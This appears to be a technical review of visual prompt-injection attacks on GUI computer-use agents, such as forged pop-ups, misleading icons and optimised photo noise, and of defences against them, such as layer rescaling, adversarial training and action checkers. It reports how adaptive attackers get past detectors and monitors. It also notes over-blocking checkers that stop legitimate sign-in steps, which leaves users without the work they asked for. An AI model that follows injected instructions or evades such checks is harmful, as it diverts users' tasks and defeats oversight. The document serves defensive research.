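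The study tested single clicks. In a full run, an agent might notice that it had opened the wrong page and go back, so the attack could just add a few steps instead of making the task fail. The attacker also has to know the instruction and the correct target, and be able to put icons anywhere on the screen. An advertiser or reviewer has much less freedom.

An agent that misses its target in this way needs a different remedy from one that has adopted a new goal, because its plan still looks normal. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for an independent check on what an agent believes it is clicking and why.

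### Attention weights and layers

To process a screenshot, a model cuts it into small patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Pieces of text become tokens too. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2-VL-7B. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms each token separately. The attention part computes

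$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

$s_{ij}$ scores how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the information token $j$ carries, and $o_i$ is the information token $i$receives. The weights for each token $i$ add up to 1, so more attention to a dialog leaves less for everything else. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

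A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large influence. The information $v_j$ may be small or irrelevant to the decision, and the MLP and later layers can amplify or cancel it.

### Attention when a pop-up appears

Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, compared attention in runs where Qwen2-VL-7B closed a pop-up with runs where it made a mistake, such as pressing "confirm". For each layer, they recorded how strongly the last token the model had produced attended to a small square of patches around the close button, and did the same for the confirm button. They then compared pairs of runs by cosine similarity:

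$$\mathrm{CosSim} = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the attention values for the same square in the two runs. A similarity of 1 means that the two patterns have the same shape.

In the first 20 or so layers, the similarity was close to 1 whether a pair contained two right answers or one right and one wrong. The two kinds of pairs differed more clearly in layers 21 to 26, especially around the close button. This suggested that the model went wrong in those late layers, so Yan and colleagues strengthened them, but the model then became worse at closing pop-ups.

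The researchers used trial and error, strengthening all 28 layers and then narrowing the range from each end while tracking the share of correct answers. The best range was layers 7 to 18, where the attention patterns had looked almost identical. They may have looked that way because cosine similarity ignores overall strength. If attention to the close button were twice as strong in one run but had the same shape, the similarity would still be 1. A later comparison of the model's full internal states, rather than its attention alone, found growing differences between right and wrong answers in the chosen layers.

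### What the rescaling does

LaSM changes a model without retraining it. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it multiplies every attention and MLP weight matrix in layers 7 to 18 by 1.1 and leaves the other layers unchanged.

The effect is larger than 10% because several of these matrices act one after another. Two of them produce the scores $s_{ij}$, so the differences between scores grow by a factor of about $1.1^2 = 1.21$, which concentrates attention on the tokens that already scored highest. Two more produce the attention output, so it also grows by about 21%. The MLP has three matrices, and its output grows by roughly a third. The procedure amplifies whatever those layers were already doing and includes no information about which part of the screen is the dialog.

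The rescaling factor has to be chosen carefully. In one test, Qwen2-VL-7B closed 1% of pop-ups with no rescaling, 29% with a factor of 1.05 and 95% with 1.1, but only 54% with 1.25 and 3% with 1.35. With a factor of 0.6, the output was disordered.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 screenshots, made by adding 12 kinds of pop-up to 200 originals. The pop-ups came in three sizes and two text colours, and their wording either matched the user's request or was unrelated to it. A defence counted as successful only if the model chose to close the pop-up.

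| Model | Pop-up text | Without LaSM | With LaSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Unrelated | 19% | 66% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Matched to the request | 15% | 68% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | Unrelated | 69% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | Matched to the request | 61% | 78% |

The paper also claims a success rate above 95% for every kind of pop-up, but Qwen2-VL-7B reached that level only when the researchers added a prompt telling the model to close the page if nothing on it was useful.

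These results show a large change in behaviour, but not that the model got better at judging pop-ups. Every screenshot contained one, so a model that always answered "close" would have scored 100%. An agent that correctly ignored a small pop-up and continued the task would have failed. The close button was also the first example answer in the prompt, and with a factor of 1.4, Qwen2-VL-7B repeated that answer over and over. Some of the gain could therefore come from a stronger tendency to give that answer.

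A test with OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, a model trained to operate interfaces, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The model answers with coordinates and was given a different prompt, but its rate still rose from 13% to 85%.

### Recorded runs

The supplement to *LaSM* reports a test on 224 recorded phone tasks with 687 steps, all of which OS-Atlas-Pro-7B had answered correctly. The researchers put a pop-up on one random step of each task, followed by a clean copy of the same screen. To complete a task, the model had to close the pop-up and get every other step right.

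With the pop-up at the top of the screen, the model completed 42 tasks (19%) without LaSM and 68 (30%) with it. With LaSM, the completion rate rose from 32% to 35% for pop-ups in the middle and from 36% to 47% for those at the bottom.

The share of correct steps fell from 80.0% to 78.7%, an average that combines gains on the pop-ups with losses elsewhere. Yan and colleagues describe the loss of normal performance as minimal because the overall drop is small. Converting the published percentages into counts for the pop-ups at the top separates the gains from the losses.

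| | Without LaSM | With LaSM |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups closed, of 224 | 44 | 94 |
| Ordinary steps failed, of 687 | 2 | 64 |
| Tasks completed, of 224 | 42 | 68 |

LaSM closed 50 more pop-ups but broke about 62 ordinary steps that the model had previously got right. These tasks average about three ordinary steps, and with an error rate of 9% per step, the model would get through three in a row only about 75% of the time. This explains why it closed 94 pop-ups but completed only 68 tasks. The same error rate would cause more failures in longer tasks.

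The researchers also noticed the gap between closed pop-ups and completed tasks, and they identified two situations in which the model often failed. On a nearly empty screen, it tended to obey the pop-up, perhaps because there was little else to look at. When the recorded step involved typing, it almost always ignored the pop-up and kept typing, possibly because the on-screen keyboard had become a cue to type.

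The next screenshot in these runs was the same whatever the model did, so the test could not measure extra steps, detours or recovery. LaSM is also not designed to distinguish malicious dialogs from legitimate ones. Yan and colleagues leave that task to the model's understanding.

### Does attention cause the diversion?

LaSM is an intervention, so it shows that processing in the rescaled layers affects the choice, but not that attention is responsible. Rescaling only the attention matrices reduced the share of pop-ups that Qwen2-VL-7B closed from 8% with no defence to 1%. Rescaling only the MLP matrices reduced it to 0.5%, while rescaling both raised it to 85%. If misdirected attention were the whole problem, strengthening the attention matrices alone should have helped at least a little.

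Attention to the close button increased when the researchers rescaled layers 7 to 18. This is consistent with attention driving the choice, but also with the model choosing to close the pop-up for some other reason and then attending to the button it was about to name.

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) describes a pixel attack that aims to control a model's attention. A seller on a shopping website adds faint noise to a product photo. An optimisation program tunes the noise so that the model's attention to the screenshot concentrates on that photo. When a user asked an agent to choose among five products, it picked the seller's in 84% of cases on average, compared with about 20% for the unaltered photo. A filter for malicious instructions would have nothing to detect, because the photo contains no command and buying a product is what the user asked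 for.

Optimising the noise to concentrate attention also worked better than optimising it directly for the desired answer, with success rates of 93% and 60% respectively in one setting with Qwen3-VL. This is good evidence that targeting attention is an effective way to attack the agent. But the noise changes the model's whole internal representation of the photo, so it may also make the model rate the product more favourably. A cleaner test would keep the noise but restore the original attention weights, then check whether the agent returned to its earlier choice.

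*Gaze Heads* (2026) changes the attention weights directly, without altering the image. The researchers gave a vision-language model strips of six pictures and identified 100 heads that seemed to track the picture the model was describing. When they forced those heads to attend to a different picture, the model's answer matched that picture 83% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Forcing randomly chosen heads did not redirect the answer, and forcing every head destroyed the output.

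This is the most direct evidence that attention can determine what a model responds to, at least in certain heads. It also helps explain why averaging attention over a whole layer can be misleading, since most heads may have little effect on the choice. But describing a picture is much simpler than deciding whether to respond to a dialog. None of these studies tested whether an agent returns to the user's task when its attention is forced away from a pop-up and everything else is left unchanged.

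### From open models to closed ones

The experiments on internal attention need a model's weights, which the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT do not release. In the pop-up study, Zhang and colleagues tested only closed models, because open ones were too weak at computer tasks in 2024. They acknowledge that this made it harder to explain why the attack worked.

Findings about model internals vary even among open models. LaSM worked best on layers 7 to 18 of Qwen2-VL-7B, but on layers 15 to 21 of OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, a further-trained version of the same model. It also helped less on two newer interface models built on Qwen3-VL, raising the rate of closing pop-ups from 15% to 30% for MAI-UI-8B and from 2% to 35% for GELab-Zero-4B. We therefore can't infer the right layer range for Claude or GPT from the range found in another model.

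Attacks carry over from one model to another more easily than explanations of why they work. Seip and Hein found that photos altered to attack one model also worked on further-trained versions of it. An attacker could therefore use a public model to prepare a photo that works against a company's agent built on that model. The finding doesn't show that the same photo would work on an unrelated closed model.

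Planted icons optimised against UI-TARS, an open model, led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to miss on 22% of screenshots, and icons optimised against GUI-Owl were equally effective. The models are evidently all vulnerable to misleading icons, but the internal process behind this may differ between them. Anthropic or OpenAI could check whether it does by repeating the attention experiments on their own models.

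## Which defences keep an agent on its task?

A defence works if the agent obeys fewer injections, completes more of the user's tasks under attack, and completes as many as before when there is no attack. The first condition is easy to meet alone, because an agent that refuses to act obeys no injections, but it also completes no tasks. LaSM, which rescales some of a model's layers, had a milder version of this trade-off. It made a phone agent close more pop-ups but fail more ordinary steps.

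A second model that checks each action before the agent carries it out gives the best results on all three measures. With three agents, it cut attack success by at least 90% and changed clean success only slightly. The checker does much worse when the attack looks like an ordinary sign-in prompt, and it sometimes blocks legitimate actions.

### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest defence is a warning in the agent's instructions. In the 2024 pop-up study, Zhang and colleagues told agents to ignore pop-ups and separately tried labelling the pop-up as an advertisement. They conclude that these measures lower the click rate by no more than 25% in relative terms. That figure is presumably an average, because the label alone lowered one agent's rate by more than that, from 93% to 67%.

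Even the GPT-4 Turbo agent that received a warning at every step clicked at least once in 44% of tasks, and on a real machine one click may be enough for an attacker. Warnings also did little to help most models in the 2024 phone notification tests.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues recently tested three published warnings, including the one from the 2024 pop-up study, on agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B. Against the agent that worked from screenshots alone, the attack succeeded 92% of the time without a warning and 97% to 99% with one. Against the agent that also received a list of the page's controls, it succeeded 89% of the time without a warning and 89% to 94% with one. The small increases may be chance, since the runs covered the same 180 pages three times each, but the warnings gave no protection.

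In-Context Defense, which gives an agent four examples of reasoning about an attack before acting, helped one of the two agents. The screenshot agent then dismissed pop-ups that resembled the examples, and the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 37%. For the agent with the list of controls, the rate stayed at 91%.

### Why fewer clicks may not save the task

An agent that clicks on injections less often may still lose too many steps to finish its task. Suppose an agent has a limit of 15 steps, and a defence lowers its chance of losing each step from 92% to 50%. In the model of lost steps, its chance of finishing a five-step task rises from 0.5% to 94%, but its chance of finishing a ten-step task rises from almost zero to only 15%.

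The advertisement label had a similarly limited effect in the 2024 study, where the screenshot agent recovered only half of the tasks it had lost to the pop-up.

A defence can also stop the agent from obeying the pop-up but leave the page blocked. The filter in *FocusAgent* did this by hiding a box that the agent needed to close. An agent may also give up when it sees a suspicious screen. The user is then safe from that attack, but the attacker can still stop the agent from working.

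### Training against an attacker that learns

Developers can train an agent on injections so that it learns to continue with the user's task. OpenAI did this for Atlas after its own attack-finding model discovered the resignation-letter attack. Attackers can look for injections outside a fixed training collection, so Hashmi and colleagues train an attacker alongside the agent in *AdvSim2Real*.

Their agent is the small text-reading model that fills in web forms on a simulated website. The simulator and the judge, which decides whether a run completed the task, stay unchanged throughout training. Before introducing attacks, the researchers train the agent on tasks that a second model invents. It writes a goal and a starting page, the agent attempts the task several times, and the task writer receives a reward based on

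$$q(p) = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeeded. The reward is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The agent learns by comparing its attempts at the same task, so a task with the same result every time teaches it nothing. A penalty for repetition discourages the task writer from producing the same task again and again. The agent then trains on new tasks from the improved writer, and the whole cycle runs three times.

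In the second stage, the task writer stops learning and an attacker starts. The researchers save several clean runs of each task. The attacker proposes a notice and the moment to show it, and the simulator replays each saved run up to that moment, adds the notice and lets the agent continue. Leaving out a penalty for repetition, the attacker's reward is

$$R_A = \frac{\sum_i c_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

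Here $c_i$ is 1 if clean run $i$ succeeded, $b_i$ is 1 if the attacked version failed, and $v_i$ is 1 if the notice appeared. Suppose three of four clean runs succeeded, the notice appeared every time, and two of those three failed when attacked. The reward is then 2/3. The fourth run adds nothing to the reward because the agent failed it even without the attack.

The agent then trains on a mixture of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and tasks with no attack. The old attacks are there so that it doesn't forget how to handle them. This cycle also runs three times.

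Hashmi and colleagues tested the result on 150 separate tasks, using the attackers from training and Kimi-K3, which was not part of training. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75% | 48% | 23% |
| After training on tasks | 79% | 54% | – |
| After training on tasks and attacks | 81% | 57% | 31% |

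In one test, a notice on the page told the agent to click a forbidden "Reset all" button. The untrained agent clicked it, but the fully trained one completed the task, even though the notice was present before five of its actions.

About two thirds of the improvement against the training attackers came before the agent had seen any injection, so general practice at filling in forms evidently helped it complete tasks under attack too. When the researchers skipped this practice and trained only on attacks, the agent still completed 57% of tasks under attack, but its completion rate without attacks was five points lower. The two kinds of training seem to provide some of the same resistance. The comparison is rough, because skipping the first stage also changed the task writer and the amount of training.

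Against Kimi-K3's attacks, most of the gain came from the agent getting better at its tasks in general. Training raised completion by 7.7 points under attack and by 6.4 points without an attack, so the drop caused by the attack barely changed, from 51.9 points to 50.6. Training did make the agent less likely to get stuck under these attacks. The share of runs that used up all 12 actions without a final message fell from 28% to about 15%.

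Hashmi and colleagues measured whether the agent completed the user's task, but not whether it did what the attacker wanted. They also did not check that each task was still possible after the notice appeared. In a real browser, the first stage of training raised success on clean tasks from 26% to 44%, as judged by a program that inspected the submitted form. They never ran the agent in a browser after training it on attacks, so the evidence for its extra resistance comes only from the simulator.

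The method also takes a lot of computation. One recorded round of the first stage used two large graphics processors for almost 21 hours. The developer does this computation, and it adds no checking time when the agent runs.

### Training on altered screenshots and text

Testing resistance to a forged dialog in a screenshot requires an agent that can see the screenshot. In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents that receive both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. Their attacker changes the page's code, which alters both inputs, to try to obtain private information such as a password.

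The researchers first ran an untrained Gemma-3-27B agent on simple web tasks, with the attack in its text input, its image input or both. The attack reduced task completion from 37% to about 16% in all three cases, but the agent revealed private data less often when the attack was only in the text (24% of runs) than when it was only in the image (34%) or in both (36%).

In the first of three training stages, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's successful runs, both with and without attacks. It also learns from successful attacks, because it will later play both attacker and agent.

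The second stage starts with successful steps on clean pages. The stronger model adds an attack to each page without changing the correct action. Another model, which can see both versions of the page, writes reasoning that leads to that action and discusses only the task. The smaller model then learns to produce the same reasoning and action from the altered page.

In the third stage, the smaller model plays against itself under these rewards.

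| Outcome | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, data safe | +1 | −1 |
| Task failed, data safe | −1 | −1 |
| Data revealed | −1 | +1 |

The agent cannot do well by refusing everything, because a failed task is as bad for it as a leak. The agent and the attacker both lose when the task fails without a leak, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, although Liu, Li and colleagues call it that.

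On tasks from VisualWebArena, which the model had not trained on, the full procedure lowered the attacker's success rate in getting the agent to leak data from 41.2% to 21.4%. The agent's task completion rate rose from 6.2% to only 10.2%.

According to the abstract, the training doubles "task completion efficiency". The rise from 6.2% to 10.2% is an increase of about 65%, so that comparison doesn't support a doubling. A higher completion rate also doesn't show that runs became shorter, because an agent could complete more tasks and still need as many steps per task.

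Teaching the model never to mention the attack may help the agent concentrate on its task, but an agent that silently ignores an attack gives the user no warning. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would also have less evidence of the attack.

### A trained click checker

A developer can leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model to check its clicks. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes one such checker, called DUDE. It takes the screenshot, the user's task and the position of the proposed click, then classifies the click as legitimate, deceptive or useless. Only a click classified as legitimate goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent has to try something else.

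The checker also states its confidence, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. During training, its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if the judgement is correct} \\ -\alpha\,\omega\,\gamma & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A confident mistake is therefore penalised more than a hesitant one. The factor $\alpha$ adjusts the penalty according to how clear the case is. The weight $\omega$ is 10 for approving a deceptive click and 1 for rejecting a legitimate one. Removing this weighting raised the checker's approval rate for deceptive clicks from about 10% to 28%.

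A second model then reads examples that the checker got wrong and writes guidance based on them. The checker receives this guidance with each new click, so it needs no further training.

The researchers tested 200 tasks across news, booking, shopping and software pages. The table shows two checkers, a small one built on Qwen3-VL-2B and a larger one on UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share in which the agent fell for a deceptive element.

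| Agent | No checker | Small checker | Larger checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.5%; 2.0% | 33.5%; 0% | 63.5%; 0.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 43.5%; 23.5% | 35.5%; 0% | 58.0%; 1.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.5%; 4.0% | 36.5%; 2.5% | 60.5%; 1.5% |

UI-TARS is the most informative case because it was the only agent that deceptive elements often fooled. The small checker prevented every deception but lowered the agent's success rate by eight points. The larger checker let a few deceptions through but raised the success rate by 14.5 points, a benefit that a comparison of deception rates alone would miss.

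For the other two agents, most of the benefit had little to do with deception. About 86% of GLM's runs without a checker failed because it clicked on nothing useful. The checker rejected those clicks too and gave the agent another chance. Testing the agents with a checker that allows the same number of retries but doesn't look for deception would show how much of the gain came from recognising deceptive elements.

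The step counts are hard to trust. With the larger checker, the agents' average number of steps fell from 16–29 to about 4. But according to the description of the experiment, each agent could take at most three steps per task, which would make most of these averages impossible. The researchers also report that UI-TARS's average time per task fell from 218 to 48 seconds, although it processed 63% more tokens. A tester would need to know which step limit applied before relying on that reduction.

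The tests also used static screenshots, so a successful click shows that the agent chose the right element, but not that it could handle the next page or recover from a mistake.

### Checking each action before it happens

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes DeAction, a checker that needs no special training and works with any agent. DeAction checks whether an action is "aligned". An action can be clumsy or unsuccessful and still be aligned, but it must serve the user's request rather than an instruction on the screen, have no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and plausibly contribute to the task. DeAction therefore looks for the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks, which is useful because ordinary interruptions also divert agents.

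DeAction holds back each action the agent proposes. A language model then makes a quick check and approves the action if it is obviously necessary, such as opening the email program when the user wants to send an email.

If there is any doubt, the model carries out a longer analysis. It looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. If it rejects the action, the agent receives the explanation and proposes another action, up to three times in the experiments.

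The checker also needs a record of what happened earlier in the run. After each action, another model writes a short summary of what changed on the screen. A summary averages 41 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot. In a test on recorded runs, the checker detected bad actions better with these summaries than with all the earlier screenshots.

The researchers tested DeAction on tasks from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark with planted instructions in web content, and on ordinary OSWorld tasks without attacks.

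| Agent | Attack success, without → with DeAction | Success under attack | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

DeAction improved Claude's task completion under attack the most. OpenAI's agent had little room to improve because it was already completing 82% of users' tasks. It also followed the attacker's instructions in 42% of runs, so it must have done both in at least 24%. DeAction mainly protected that agent's users from harm they might not have noticed.

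The attack results are all even percentages, so they probably come from 50 tasks per agent. The fall in attack success is too large to be chance, but a difference of a few points between two defences may amount to only one or two tasks. The clean success rates come from a different benchmark, so comparing them with success rates under attack would not show how much damage remains.

With OpenCUA, a warning in the system prompt lowered attack success only from 32% to 24%. InferAct, an earlier action checker, lowered it to 22%, and DeAction lowered it to 2%. But under attack, OpenCUA completed 70% of tasks with InferAct and 60% with DeAction, so a user who cared only about finished tasks might prefer InferAct despite the higher attack success.

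DeAction's checks took an average of 7.2 seconds of each 28.1-second step. The quick check was enough for 45% of actions. DeAction rejected the proposed action in 16% of steps, and the agent found an acceptable alternative in 78% of those cases. A rejected action takes time but doesn't count as a step, because nothing happens on the screen. The number of steps therefore doesn't reflect this delay.

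### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm on a legitimate dialog can stop the user's task as effectively as an attack. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects each good action with independent probability $f$, and the first rejection ends the run. The chance of getting through a task with $k$ actions is

$$P(\text{no false alarm}) = (1-f)^k$$

With a false alarm rate of 5%, a ten-action task gets through only 60% of the time.

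Letting the agent try again helps if there is another way to do the task. For example, the agent can often reject a cookie notice instead of accepting it. But if a booking site has signed the user out, the agent may have to sign in before it can continue. A checker that treats sign-in prompts as suspicious is likely to reject every attempt, and the agent will either give up or keep trying until it reaches the step limit. A checker that approves every sign-in prompt will also approve forged ones.

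Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on 2,264 recorded actions, 1,000 of which human annotators had judged misaligned. With GPT-5.1 Instant, the model used in the live tests, DeAction caught 86% of the misaligned actions, and 73% of its alarms were correct, which implies false alarms on about 25% of the good actions. With the slower GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 77% and raised false alarms on about 7%.

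Misaligned actions are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in this collection. If 10 in 1,000 actions were misaligned, the slower version would raise about eight correct alarms and nearly 70 false ones. But the live false alarm rate may be lower than in the collection. Even with attacks included, the Instant version flagged only 16% of live steps.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also tested DeAction on harmless pages, half of them with a cookie banner. It raised a false alarm in 5 of 60 runs with the screenshot agent and in 43 of 60 with the agent that received a list of controls. If the second agent used all eight of its permitted steps in every run, a false alarm rate of about 15% per step would produce 43 interrupted runs.

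Their test is harsher than the original. They replaced the checking model with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B and ended each run at the first alarm, whereas Ning and colleagues let the agent revise its action. The result is a warning about running the checker on a small model, but it doesn't show how often the original version would interrupt a user.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark to test each defence against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker cannot inspect the defence's weights but can revise the page after failed attempts, within a limit of ten trials. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker achieved the final goal, first with fixed pages and then with adapted ones.

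| Defence | Screenshot agent | Agent with list of controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 89% |
| WARD-2B, a page detector | 92% → 96% | 87% → 92% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24% → 78% | 16% → 81% |
| DeAction, with a small model | 61% → 88% | 70% → 74% |
| In-Context Defense | 37% → 70% | 91% → 95% |

Across all the defences tested, adapted attacks succeeded in an average of 92% of runs with either agent. The lowest rate for any combination was 70%.

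Most defences failed even before the attacker adapted. The fixed pop-ups look like ordinary requests, and the screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. Several of these defences reduced attack success to nearly zero against older pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly. The defences seem to detect suspicious wording more readily than harmful results.

SnapGuard's low rates against the fixed pages were partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and in many cases plain borders around the image were enough to trigger that check. DeAction's alarms were better founded, because it flagged pop-ups requesting notifications or a browser extension that the user's task didn't require. Requests to sign in or prove that the visitor is human look more relevant to the task, so they are harder to reject on those grounds.

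The benchmark used small models and pages with a static background image. Its results are strong evidence that the defences miss disguised attacks, but they cannot show how many user tasks the defences would save on a working website.

Retraining a detector on the new attacks stopped them, but had a serious drawback. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already trained the detector in three cycles against attacks designed to fool it. They intended it for malicious text and visible content, and they warn that it may miss attacks that use invisible changes to an image. The benchmark's pop-ups were fully visible, but the detector missed nearly all of them before it was retrained.

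Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then trained WARD-2B further on their own attack pages, and the attack success rate fell to zero for both agents. They also tested harmless versions of the pages, with a legitimate notice in place of the attack. The original detector had flagged 1% of these, while the retrained one flagged 39% with the screenshot agent and 77% with the other. The retrained detector also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from an older benchmark, where the original had flagged none. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks, so it would often stop an agent at the sign-in and consent prompts that ordinary tasks require.
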